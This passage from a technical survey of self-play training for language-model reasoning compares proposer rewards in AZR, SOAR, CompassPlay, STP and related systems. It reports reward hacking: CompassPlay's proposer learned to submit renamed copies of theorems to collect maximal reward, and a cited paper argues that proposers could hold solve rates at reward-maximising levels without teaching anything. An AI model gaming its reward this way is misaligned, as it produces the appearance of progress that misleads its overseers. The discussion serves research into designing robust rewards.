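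Zhao and colleagues also suggest that skill in code amplifies the benefit of self-play, because the coder model started behind the general one in maths and finished 0.7 points ahead. This is weak evidence, since one AIME problem changes the maths average by 0.56 points. The coder model's final lead of 6.4 points in code is more reliable, but it already led by 4.6 points before training.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained much less than the Qwen models. SimpleRL-Zoo, which uses human-collected maths problems, raised the same model's score by 4.5 points and beat AZR in both code and maths. Self-play seems to need a base model that can already write reasonable puzzles and sometimes solve them, but one Llama run isn't enough to establish that.

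### Which parts of the recipe matter

The general 7B model scored lower when Zhao and colleagues left out induction or the past problems, and most of the drop was in maths.

| Version | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| No past problems in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |

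Training only on predicting outputs produced half of the full gain. Removing induction lowered the maths score by five points but the code score by only one, which is odd, since induction is the only task in which the solver writes programs. Removing abduction as well lowered the overall score by another half a point and slightly raised the code score, which suggests that abduction contributed little. With one run per version, half a point means very little. The five-point losses in maths are more convincing because three reduced versions all show losses of that size. A version that trained only the solver lost 1.4 points, which gives some evidence of how much the proposer's reward matters.

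### How large a difference could be luck?

Each AIME test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. AMC 2023 has 40 problems, worth 2.5 points each. The coder model's rise from 6.7 to 20.0 on AIME 2024 means it solved six problems instead of two. If the 30 AIME problems are a random sample of similar ones, a score of 20% has a standard error of about seven points.

The maths gain also appears on larger tests. On MATH500, the coder model got 93 more problems right, a gain of 18.6 points (the AZR paper lists it as 22.6, which doesn't match the scores). Its gains on Minerva and OlympiadBench were about as large. The size of the small tests matters more for close rankings, such as the 1.8-point lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero.

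Greedy decoding makes a score repeatable for one set of weights, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if the model were trained again. The AZR paper gives a single score per model, with no spread across random seeds. The choice of checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the model that researchers test, can also make a method look better than it is, because scores fluctuate during training and the best of many checkpoints will usually look better than a typical one. Liu and colleagues, for instance, reported peak scores for R-Zero, a rival self-play system, because its scores fell in later rounds.

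### What reruns have found

The most informative rerun is in *CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different proposer reward and uses AZR as its baseline. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with AZR's method for 200 steps, three times with different seeds, and averaged the 11 evaluations between steps 150 and 200. This reduces the influence of a lucky run or checkpoint. Four of its maths tests also appear in the original evaluation:

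| Test | Original AZR run | Rerun, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.0 → 72.6 | 53.4 → 60.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 → 57.5 | 45.0 → 43.9 |
| Minerva | 17.3 → 36.4 | 18.0 → 26.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.9 → 38.2 | 19.3 → 30.4 |

The average gain on these four tests was 17.9 points in the original run and 6.5 in the rerun. The starting scores are close, so a different way of measuring the base model can't explain much of the gap. Training length may explain some of it, since the original runs lasted 500 steps. Random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain all of it, because the three reruns had a standard deviation of 2.6 points on MATH500 and their mean was 12 points below the original result.

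The rerun did much better in code, where its score rose from 46.6 to 56.9. However, two of its three code tests involve working out a program's input or output, which is close to AZR's training tasks. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) also ran AZR's code on the 3B and 7B coder models in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They confirmed improvements when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the untrained models did better with many attempts, which raises the question of whether self-play adds new ability.

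The main figures for newer base models come from Liu and colleagues at Meta, who report running AZR's public code for 640 steps. They tested the models on seven maths and four general reasoning sets, but no programming tests. For AIME, they averaged 32 sampled answers per problem, which gives a steadier score than one greedy answer. The overall average rose from 35.8 to 40.7 on Qwen3-4B-Base and from 43.0 to 46.5 on Qwen3-8B-Base. On two OctoThinker models, which had extra training to prepare them for reinforcement learning, it rose from 14.7 to 21.7 at 3B and from 20.5 to 29.4 at 8B. The larger model gained more than the smaller one in the OctoThinker family, but less in the Qwen3 family.

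These figures need some caution. The same paper repeats all 11 of AZR's scores on Qwen3-4B-Base as the results of another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues' own system used AZR's proposer reward. Two separate training runs are unlikely to match to a tenth of a point on every test. On Qwen3-8B-Base, AZR and the researchers' own system also have identical scores on both AIME tests.

Other papers add less new evidence than their tables suggest. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists AZR results for both Qwen3 models but takes them from Liu and colleagues. *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 200 steps of AZR made Qwen3-4B-Base worse, from 55.7 to 49.5. But four of its maths scores for the trained model match Liu and colleagues' figures exactly, while its scores for the untrained model are far higher than theirs,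 such as 94.5 against 72.6 on the school maths test GSM8K. The apparent loss probably comes from comparing two different evaluation set-ups. The paper's results for a 7B model have a similar problem, since the code scores before and after training match those in the original AZR paper, but under a different model name. Its remaining result is for a 3B instruction-tuned model, whose score barely changed, from 40.4 to 39.9.

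Base models have also improved. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares three recent base models, with between 35 and 120 billion parameters, on a newer selection of LiveCodeBench problems. They solved 34.7% to 60.4% on a single attempt, whereas AZR's 7B coder model solved 31.7% of the older selection after self-play. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base scored 74.4 on MATH500 before self-play, above the 72.6 that AZR's coder model reached in 2025. Self-play raised its score by only 2.2 points.

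## Which problems should the proposer be rewarded for writing?

AZR's proposer reward, 1 minus the solve rate, is highest for problems that the solver usually gets wrong, although Zhao and colleagues write that it is highest for tasks of "moderate difficulty". With eight attempts, the best problem for the proposer is one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, and with 64 attempts, about one time in sixteen.

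Other researchers still use the rule. *More* (October 2026) scores its proposer the same way, with eight attempts per problem.

### How hard is the ideal problem?

Suppose the solver has a chance p of getting a problem right on each attempt, and makes n attempts. On average, a fraction 1 − p of the attempts fail, and the proposer receives this fraction as its reward. The exception is when all n attempts fail, where the reward would be 1 but the rule sets it to 0. That happens with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected reward is:

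E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

The same expression can be written as (1 − p) · (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)), which is the chance that one given attempt fails and at least one of the others succeeds. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives n(1 − p)^(n−1) = 1, so the best success rate is:

p* = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1))

| Attempts per problem | Best success rate for the proposer | Expected reward there |
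|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Making more attempts at each problem gives a more accurate estimate of the solve rate, but it also changes which problems earn the highest reward. The only thing that stops the proposer from writing ever harder problems is the risk that every attempt fails, and this risk shrinks as the number of attempts, n, grows. A researcher who raises n to reduce noise therefore also makes the curriculum harder, perhaps unintentionally. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which applies self-play to software engineering, proves that its own proposer reward is also highest at a single success rate, after accounting for the randomness of the attempts.

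### Where does the solver learn most?

A common alternative is p(1 − p), the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls this quantity learnability and uses it to choose among existing problems. It peaks at p = 0.5 regardless of how many attempts the solver makes.

| Success rate p | Expected AZR reward, 8 attempts | Expected AZR reward, 64 attempts | p(1 − p) |
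|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Problems with success rates of 25% and 75% have the same variance, but with eight attempts per problem, AZR rewards the proposer more than twice as much for the harder one.

The variance matters because it sets the size of the solver's average update. Let R be the average of ∇ log π over the solver's right answers to a problem, and W the average over its wrong ones. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so making some more likely must make others less likely, and p·R + (1 − p)·W = 0. The direction that raises the solver's success rate is ∇p = p·R. Combining the two equations gives:

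∇p = p(1 − p) · (R − W)

This applies to AZR's solver. Bay and Yearick found that under GRPO the factor in front is the square root of p(1 − p), which also peaks at one half. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches the same answer by showing that the average absolute advantage is largest when the solver succeeds half the time.

By this measure, AZR's preference for harder problems does little harm with eight attempts, where the best rate is p = 0.26 and p(1 − p) is still about three-quarters of its maximum. With 64 attempts, the best rate falls to p = 0.06, and p(1 − p) is only about a quarter of its maximum.

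A different rule for updating the solver can also justify rewarding harder problems. If the solver's update averages over its successes and ignores its failures, it follows R alone. From the equations above, R equals (1 − p) · (R − W), and the factor 1 − p grows as problems get harder, just as AZR's reward does. *ANCORA* (2026) trains its solver with an update that puts extra weight on rare successes, and tries three proposer rewards. One is 4p(1 − p), another gives extra credit for very low success rates, and the third rewards only problems that the solver rarely solves. AZR's solver uses an ordinary update, so this argument doesn't support AZR's reward.

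*LearnAlign* (2025) describes p(1 − p) as the product of how often the model sees a correct solution and how much room it has to improve. This intuition is reasonable, but a large update on one problem need not make the model better at others. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* acknowledges that the known proof that maximising p(1 − p) maximises expected improvement applies to a very simplified setting.

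### Equally hard problems can teach different things

Suppose the solver gets each of two problems right in three out of eight attempts. The first requires keeping a running total through a nested loop, and the second depends on how a rarely used Python function pads text with spaces. The proposer receives a reward of 0.625 for each, although practice on the first seems much more likely to help the solver with other problems.

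A problem can earn a high reward even when there is nothing to learn from it. For example, a program might put its input through thousands of arithmetic steps and return the remainder after division by 4. A solver that can't follow the steps has to guess, and is right about a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that AZR's reward favours. Switching to p(1 − p) wouldn't help much, because it still gives this problem three-quarters of the maximum reward. Right and wrong attempts at this problem differ only in a lucky final digit, and neither reward takes account of that difference, which is the R − W term in the equation for ∇p.

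*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* argues that a sufficiently capable proposer could keep the solve rate at the level that earns it the most reward without teaching the solver anything useful. It lists AZR among the systems vulnerable to one such strategy.

Some researchers therefore reward other properties of a problem as well. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) rewards relevance to a target problem as well as difficulty. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains models on mathematical optimisation problems, and rewards the proposer partly for a problem's structure. It measures which recent problems were of medium difficulty for the model and uses them to update the structure it rewards. This worked better than a reward based on the solve rate. But structure is only an indirect measure of what the solver learns,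 and two newer methods try to estimate that learning more directly.

### Training a copy to see what it learns

The most literal way to find out whether a problem is useful is to train on it and then test the solver. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, do this with a system called SOAR. It starts with two copies of the same model, one as proposer and one as solver, and a set of difficult human-written problems with known answers. Each step of the proposer's training works as follows:

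1. The proposer writes several groups of 64 questions, with an answer to each. It never sees the difficult problems.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each group, for ten short reinforcement learning steps.
3. Each copy answers 64 of the difficult problems, and the system compares its accuracy with that of the solver before training.
4. The average gain of the four copies becomes the reward for every question in the group. The system then discards the copies.

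If X is a group of questions, Q the sample of difficult problems, θ the solver's weights and θ′(X) its weights after practising on X, the reward is:

R(X) = Acc(θ′(X), Q) − Acc(θ, Q)

The proposer's training uses this number as an ordinary reward, so it doesn't require differentiating through the solver's training. When the average gain over the last three steps passes one percentage point, a copy that trained on the best group becomes the new solver. The proposer then has to find questions that help this stronger model.

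SOAR also differs from AZR in having no program to check the proposer's answers. The only outside check is on the difficult problems, for which people supplied the answers.

Sundaram and colleagues tested SOAR on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From two maths collections, MATH and HARP, they kept only the problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They used half of these difficult problems for training and half for testing. To judge the proposers, they trained new solvers on the training half plus 128 extra questions, and measured pass@32, the share of test problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

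| Extra questions | MATH, hardest problems | HARP, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| From a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| From a proposer rewarded for the solver's gain | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Human-written, from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 |

SOAR's proposers wrote questions that were nearly as useful as human ones, and more useful on average than those from proposers trained with AZR's difficulty-based reward. The difficulty-trained proposers were also inconsistent, and one of the three wrote questions that helped the solver little or not at all. Their questions were much less varied too. The effective number of distinct ideas among 128 questions was 11, compared with 32 to 35 for SOAR's proposers and 35 for the untrained model.

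However, this version of AZR's reward is harsher than the original. Sundaram and colleagues measured the solve rate with 32 attempts, so the reward peaks at a success rate of 11%, although they too describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. They also gave every question in a group of 64 the group's average reward, so a good question earned no more than a poor one in the same group. This makes the comparison with SOAR's own procedure fair, but AZR scores each problem separately.

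Surprisingly, the useful questions often had wrong answers. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the groups of questions that had led to a new solver. Only 33% of the questions had fully correct answers, and 63% were mathematically well posed. One asks for the value of x given f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), without stating an equation to solve, and gives the answer as 2. The difficulty-trained proposers gave correct answers more often, for 55% of their questions, but their questions helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more than its answer when a model is stuck. This applies to a model that almost never solves its target problems, and may not hold for one that already gets a useful mix of right and wrong answers.

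The main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. A single SOAR run for a 3-billion-parameter model used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. The signal is also coarse. Each of the 64 difficult problems is worth 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the resulting reward can't distinguish the best question in a group from the worst.

### Predicting the gain from a gradient

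*CompassPlay*, from September 2026, estimates the benefit of each problem without training a copy of the solver. It compares the direction in which training on a new problem would move the solver's weights with the direction that would improve the solver on a set of reference problems.

Let L(θ) be the solver's average loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when the model considers those solutions more probable. Let g_ref be the gradient of L, and g the gradient of the same kind of loss on the new problem and its verified answer. One small training step on the new problem would change the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The benefit of that step is the fall in the reference loss:

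U = L(θ) − L(θ − ηg)

Over a short distance, a smooth function changes by approximately its gradient times the distance moved. So L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(g · g_ref), which gives:

U ≈ η(g · g_ref)

The error in this approximation is of order η², so it matters little when the step is small. We can calculate the dot product from two gradients at the current weights, without a training step.

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them. The proposer could therefore raise its reward by writing problems with very large gradients, even if most of the resulting change had nothing to do with the reference problems. CompassPlay removes the lengths and rewards only the cosine of the angle:

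r = (g · g_ref) / (|g| · |g_ref|)

A model with just two weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose the reference gradient is (1, 0), and the solver succeeds equally often on all four of these problems:

| Problem | Gradient g | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

AZR would give all four problems the same reward. The dot product ranks B first, while the cosine ranks A first because its whole effect is in the useful direction. Training on C would not help the solver with the reference problems, and training on D would make it worse at them.

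Using the cosine departs from the derivation, since for a fixed η problem B would lower the reference loss more. The evidence for the cosine comes from one pair of runs. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine version was ahead by 2.3 points in code and 3.0 in maths, but the dot product had led in maths until about step 160.

A second gap between the theory and the training is that the gradients measure what the solver would learn by imitating a correct answer, whereas it learns by reinforcement. When a problem asks for a program's output, the correct answer is just that output, such as 13 for the sum program in AZR's example, so the gradient leaves out the reasoning that would lead to it. Using reinforcement learning gradients on both sides would be closer to the real update, but in a single run this gave lower scores and took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93.

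CompassPlay still uses the solve rate to decide which problems receive the cosine reward. Only problems that the solver gets right in some attempts and wrong in others receive it, and the rest get a fixed penalty. Among the problems that qualify, the reward does not directly favour harder or easier ones.

### How much does the better reward add?

In code, the reference set is 32 problems with worked solutions from the MATH training set. The solver never trains on them and the proposer never sees them. Everything else follows AZR. The AZR scores below are from the three-seed rerun of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the scores for the two other trained versions are averages over the same last 50 steps. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

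| Training | Code, 3 tests | Maths, 5 tests | GPU-hours for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Solver only (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| AZR's reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 71 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 95 |

CompassPlay beat AZR's reward on all eight tests, by an average of 1.5 points in code and 2.7 in maths. The code gain is more reliable, because the code scores barely varied between seeds, while CompassPlay's maths scores varied by about as much as its lead. This is a little odd, given that the reference problems are all in maths.

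Calculating the gradients makes each step about a third slower, and most of CompassPlay's advantage over AZR disappears when both use the same amount of computing. After 60 GPU-hours, *CompassPlay* reports that its own method scored 57.2 in code and 47.1 in maths, while AZR scored 57.4 and 46.9. After 69 GPU-hours, when the AZR runs were almost finished, CompassPlay led by 1.0 points in code and 0.7 in maths. Its final lead is larger partly because it ran for longer.

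The reference set also means that CompassPlay relies on human data, which AZR's reward did not. The set has only 32 problems, but people wrote both the problems and their solutions, and these steer the proposer towards a particular kind of skill. One of the five maths tests, MATH500, comes from the same collection as the reference problems. The experiments don't include a run with an unrelated reference set, which would show how much the choice of those 32 problems matters.

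*CompassPlay* also compares its method with SOAR, which the CompassPlay researchers rebuilt within the AZR system because no public code existed. The SOAR run took 109 GPU-hours, against 95 for CompassPlay, and finished at 42.2 in code and 33.2 in maths, below the untrained model in both. This is poor evidence about how well SOAR would work with its original settings and a full-length run, because the rebuilt version differed from the published recipe in five ways and ran for only 20 outer steps, where the original runs had up to 200. The comparison does confirm that SOAR needs a lot of compute. Each outer step required 16 separate training runs, which together produced between two and four distinct reward values for 256 problems.

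### When the proposer can see the target

A reference problem creates a new risk if the proposer can copy it. *CompassPlay* faced this risk with theorem proving in Lean, where the proposer reads a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a new one. The reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the theorem the proposer read, so this version needed no human proofs. But the proposer could copy that theorem and rename its variables. The copy would have almost the same gradient as the original, so the cosine between the two gradients would be close to 1, the highest possible reward.

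The proposer learned to exploit this. By iteration 75, near-copies of theorems it had been shown made up 96% of the eligible new theorems. Lean correctly accepted the proofs of these copies, because a renamed theorem is still true. With a difficulty reward, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by iteration 40.

The remedy was to multiply the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy then gets zero reward. The copying rate stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to the end of the run.

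With this change, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. The final totals were almost the same, at 2,031 out of 3,323 with the change and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the gradient does seem to help, though each figure comes from a single run.

### Does training the proposer help at all?

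All these rewards are useful only if the proposer is worth training. The simplest test is to leave out the proposer's update and train the same model only on solving. The effect is small in both available comparisons with AZR.

In the original experiments, training only the solver lowered the overall score from 46.8 to 45.4, with a loss of 2.4 points in maths and 0.4 in code. In the *CompassPlay* rerun, however, which used the coder model and a different set of tests, training the proposer with AZR's reward added 1.9 points in code and took away 0.3 in maths. Each comparison has only one solver-only run, so we can say at most that AZR's proposer reward probably helps slightly, and it isn't clear whether it helps in maths or in code.

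Zhao and colleagues say that training the proposer may not be the most critical part of AZR for now. They suspect that the proposer and solver interfere with each other when they share weights, which could cancel some of the benefit.

Other systems show a clearer benefit from training the proposer. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), freezing the proposer lowered scores consistently across models and tests. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching, the solver's average reward against a fixed proposer soon levelled off near 0.9, leaving few failures to learn from. Training both roles together gave better results.

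These findings are compatible with AZR's. A frozen proposer's weights stay fixed, but in AZR's solver-only version the proposer shares weights with the solver, so its problems still change as the model learns to solve them. The examples in its prompt change too. The proposer may only need to change along with the solver, with or without a reward of its own. SOAR's results point in a similar direction, since some solvers did well on questions from an untrained proposer. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that training the proposer mainly made it produce good questions more reliably.

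The solver-only version could also run in well under the 70 GPU-hours it took. That run still measured the solve rate of every new problem, which only the proposer's reward needs. In *CompassPlay*'s timings for AZR, this measurement takes 44% of each step. Without it, 200 steps of solver-only training might take about 40 GPU-hours, and a run with the same compute budget as full AZR could last nearly 360 steps. Neither paper tests a solver-only run of that length.

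## What happens when a proof checker is the judge?

Python can show that a program returns 13 for the list [3, 8, 5], but no number of runs can show that it returns the right sum for every list. A proof checker such as Lean can settle claims about infinitely many cases at once. Someone writes a statement in Lean's formal language, followed by a proof in the same language, and Lean checks every step. Here is a short example:

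```lean
theorem square_bound (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) : 1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 := by
  nlinarith [hx.1]
```

The first line is the statement that 1 + x² is at most (1 + x)² for every real number x between 0 and 1, with the assumption about x named `hx`. The second line is the proof. On paper, one would expand (1 + x)² to 1 + 2x + x² and note that the extra 2x can't be negative. `nlinarith` is a tactic, a command that searches for steps of this sort, and `hx.1` supplies the fact that x is at least 0. A small core program, the kernel, then checks those steps, so a faulty tactic can't get a false statement accepted. Without the assumption about x, the statement would be false, since x = −1 gives 2 ≤ 0, and Lean would reject every attempt to prove it.

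Lean doesn't need a reference answer, whereas AZR relied on stored outputs. The proposer writes only the statement, and Lean can check the solver's proof even if nobody has proved that statement before. (Papers on theorem proving usually call the proposer a conjecturer and the solver a prover.) Failure is harder to interpret. If Lean rejects 32 proofs in a row, the statement might be false, or it might be true but too hard for this solver. Only a proof of its negation would show that the statement is false.

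A statement can have a valid proof and still not be worth proving. For example, "If x is both above and below 0, then x = 7" has a valid proof because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. CompassPlay's proposer learned to write renamed copies of old theorems, and Lean accepted those too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues more generally that rewarding an agent for every new state works in a maze but not in mathematics, where only some new states are interesting.

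### Learning from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system trained without human-written theorems. Minimo starts with only the axioms of one subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory) and a language model with random weights. Unlike AZR's base models, this model has not been trained on any human text.

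A model with random weights would almost never write a well-formed statement unaided, so at each step Minimo computes which continuations could still lead to one, and the model chooses among those. Once the model has begun an equation between numbers, for example, it can only fill in expressions that stand for numbers. Under 10% of its attempts failed to produce a complete statement within 150 tokens.

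The same model then guides a tree search for a proof, much as AlphaZero's network guides its search for a move. The search runs in Peano, a proof environment similar to Lean that offers a finite list of moves at each point. In the first rounds, the search proves only 10% to 20% of the conjectures. Minimo also learns from failed searches through a method called hindsight relabelling. Suppose the model conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. The search can't prove this, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo relabels those steps as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3 and trains both roles on it. When Poesia and colleagues switched relabelling off, the proposer ended up writing only easy conjectures in all three subjects.

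Minimo has no proposer reward of the kind AZR uses. It measures how improbable the current model finds each proof, and labels the least probable 10% of statements "hard", the most probable half "trivial" and the rest "easy". The proposer learns to write a statement that fits a given label, so Minimo can ask it for hard ones. After five rounds of 200 conjectures each, the proofs had become longer:

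| Subject | Average steps per proof, first round → last | Longest proof, first round → last |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 → 5 | 4 → 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 → 4.21 | 5 → 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 → 3.35 | 4 → 7 |

The models also got steadily better at theorems people had chosen, 35 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 from the Natural Number Game, a popular introduction to Lean. Only the final arithmetic model could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all n and m, which requires induction on the right variable. The experiment is tiny, but it tests Schmidhuber's worry that practice on self-made tasks may not help with outside ones, using a model with no pretraining that could explain the gain.

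The conjectures became more convoluted rather than deeper. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was that for every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Since e is the identity, both sides of the conclusion equal e. Poesia and colleagues attribute the convolution to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo never stores a proved theorem for later use, and proofs without such lemmas can be exponentially longer. The simplest way for Minimo to make a problem harder is to lengthen the statement.

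### Conjectures that the solver can barely prove

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, applied the idea to a pretrained model with the widely used proof checkers Lean and Isabelle. They were trying to improve on expert iteration, a form of RLVR in which the solver samples proofs, trains on the ones that pass and repeats. Expert iteration stalls when the remaining problems are too hard. At one point in their Isabelle experiment, only 131 of the solver's 2.5 million attempted proofs of 79,000 unproved statements were correct.

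STP, the Self-play Theorem Prover, adds easier practice. The proposer reads a theorem that the solver has already proved, together with the proof and one lemma used in it, and writes a related statement. The solver then makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each unproved statement in the original dataset. A conjecture can go into the proposer's training data only if it meets three conditions:

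1. The solver proved it at least once and at most 8 times out of 32.
2. The proof used the given lemma.
3. The conjecture was not among the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement.

The third condition discourages long statements with little content, which were Minimo's weakness. The first condition depends heavily on chance for hard conjectures. A conjecture that the solver has a 1% chance of proving on each attempt will meet that condition just over a quarter of the time.

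STP then gives some of the surviving conjectures more weight, so that the set resembles the statements in the dataset that the solver hasn't yet proved. Without this step, the proposer's best strategy might be to keep writing conjectures about a single topic.

STP's solver trains only on its accepted proofs, and each statement gets about equal weight however many proofs it has. Training this way produces larger updates on harder problems, so STP's preference for low solve rates has a stronger theoretical basis than AZR's.

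STP's proposer was given the theorem in the Lean example above and produced a harder, related conjecture that (1 + x)^(2n) ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n from 1 upwards. Another of its conjectures was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so this is true but odd, and Dong and Ma say it is unlikely to appear in any dataset.

In the Lean experiment, the solver wrote 241 million proofs and the proposer wrote 3.6 million conjectures. By the end, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 formal statements. The previous best was 13.2%, from expert iteration. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 could not be proved, for instance because the original problem had left out an assumption. If that sample is typical, about 54% of LeanWorkbook is provable, and STP had proved roughly half of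 the provable statements.

The final model also did better on two separate benchmarks, miniF2F (school competition problems) and ProofNet (university-level maths). The table gives the percentage of statements it proved within a given number of attempts.

| Model | miniF2F, 128 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | ProofNet, 128 attempts | ProofNet, 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, the base model | 50.4 | 53.3 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
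| The same model after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 54.9 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| STP on LeanWorkbook only | 57.2 | 61.1 | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| STP with the benchmarks' practice statements added | 61.2 | 65.0 | 19.5 | 23.9 |

STP gained eleven points on miniF2F with 128 attempts, but four of those points appeared only when training also included the practice statements from the two benchmarks. But the run that used only LeanWorkbook was half as long, so the practice statements may not explain all of that difference.

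Dong and Ma also compared two versions of the final training stage, one using only proofs of LeanWorkbook statements and one that added proofs of conjectures the model had written itself. Adding the conjecture proofs raised benchmark scores by about two to three points. This gain understates what self-play contributed, because practice on conjectures also helped the solver find many of the LeanWorkbook proofs.

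STP relies on human work much more than Minimo does. LeanWorkbook contains problems translated from ordinary language, and the model learned both roles from Mathlib, a large library of human-written Lean proofs. The theorems shown to the proposer always come from the dataset, so every conjecture is a variation on a human problem. Even so, *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a paper on another system for generating Lean statements, notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster in a few topics and that its shifting training data makes training unstable.

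### Variants of a single hard problem

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, can focus all its practice on one target. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AlphaZero-inspired agent that finds proofs in Lean. It trains mainly through RLVR on problems that a model has translated from ordinary language into Lean, and Nature Asia (2025) puts their number at 80 million.

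For the hardest problems, AlphaProof adds test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes a very large number of variants of the target problem, and the solver trains on them before it returns to the target. For example, if the target is an inequality that must hold for every n, a variant might set n to 2, add an assumption or change a constant. Even if every attempt at the target fails, the solver may prove some variants, and Lean identifies which ones by checking the proofs.

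The model that writes the variants stays fixed, so this is not self-play in the full sense. That model has no proposer reward to exploit, and its variants stay close to the target because it is asked to vary the target. The drawback is the amount of computation required. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof generates and learns from millions of variants to solve a single problem.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equal to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

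*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) notes that, since these results, AI systems have reached gold-medal level and helped with open research problems. STP needed 3,200 attempts per problem to reach 65.0% on miniF2F. OProver-32B, an open-weight model, reaches 93.3% with 32 attempts, according to its model card on AlphaNeural. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, OProver scores 11.3%, while STP proved 8 of 644, or 1.2%. Each OProver attempt involves more work than one of STP's, because the model looks up earlier proofs and revises its own in response to Lean's error messages. Most of the benefit comes from the error messages, according to the model card. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* stores each lemma it proves and reuses it in later steps, which Minimo could not do.

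### Programs that come with proofs

Formal proof can also replace the unit tests that usually check code. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a self-play system, PSV, around Verus, a tool that checks programs in the Rust language against a formal specification. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the specification has three parts:

- The list contains at least one number.
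- No number in the list is larger than the result.
- The result is equal to some number in the list.

If Verus accepts a program for finding the largest number in a list, the program's result meets the specification for every non-empty list. But the specification can be too weak. If it required only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, and not that the result be in the list, a program that always returned the largest integer Rust can store would pass. PSV checks that a proposed specification is well formed, but not that it describes a useful function.

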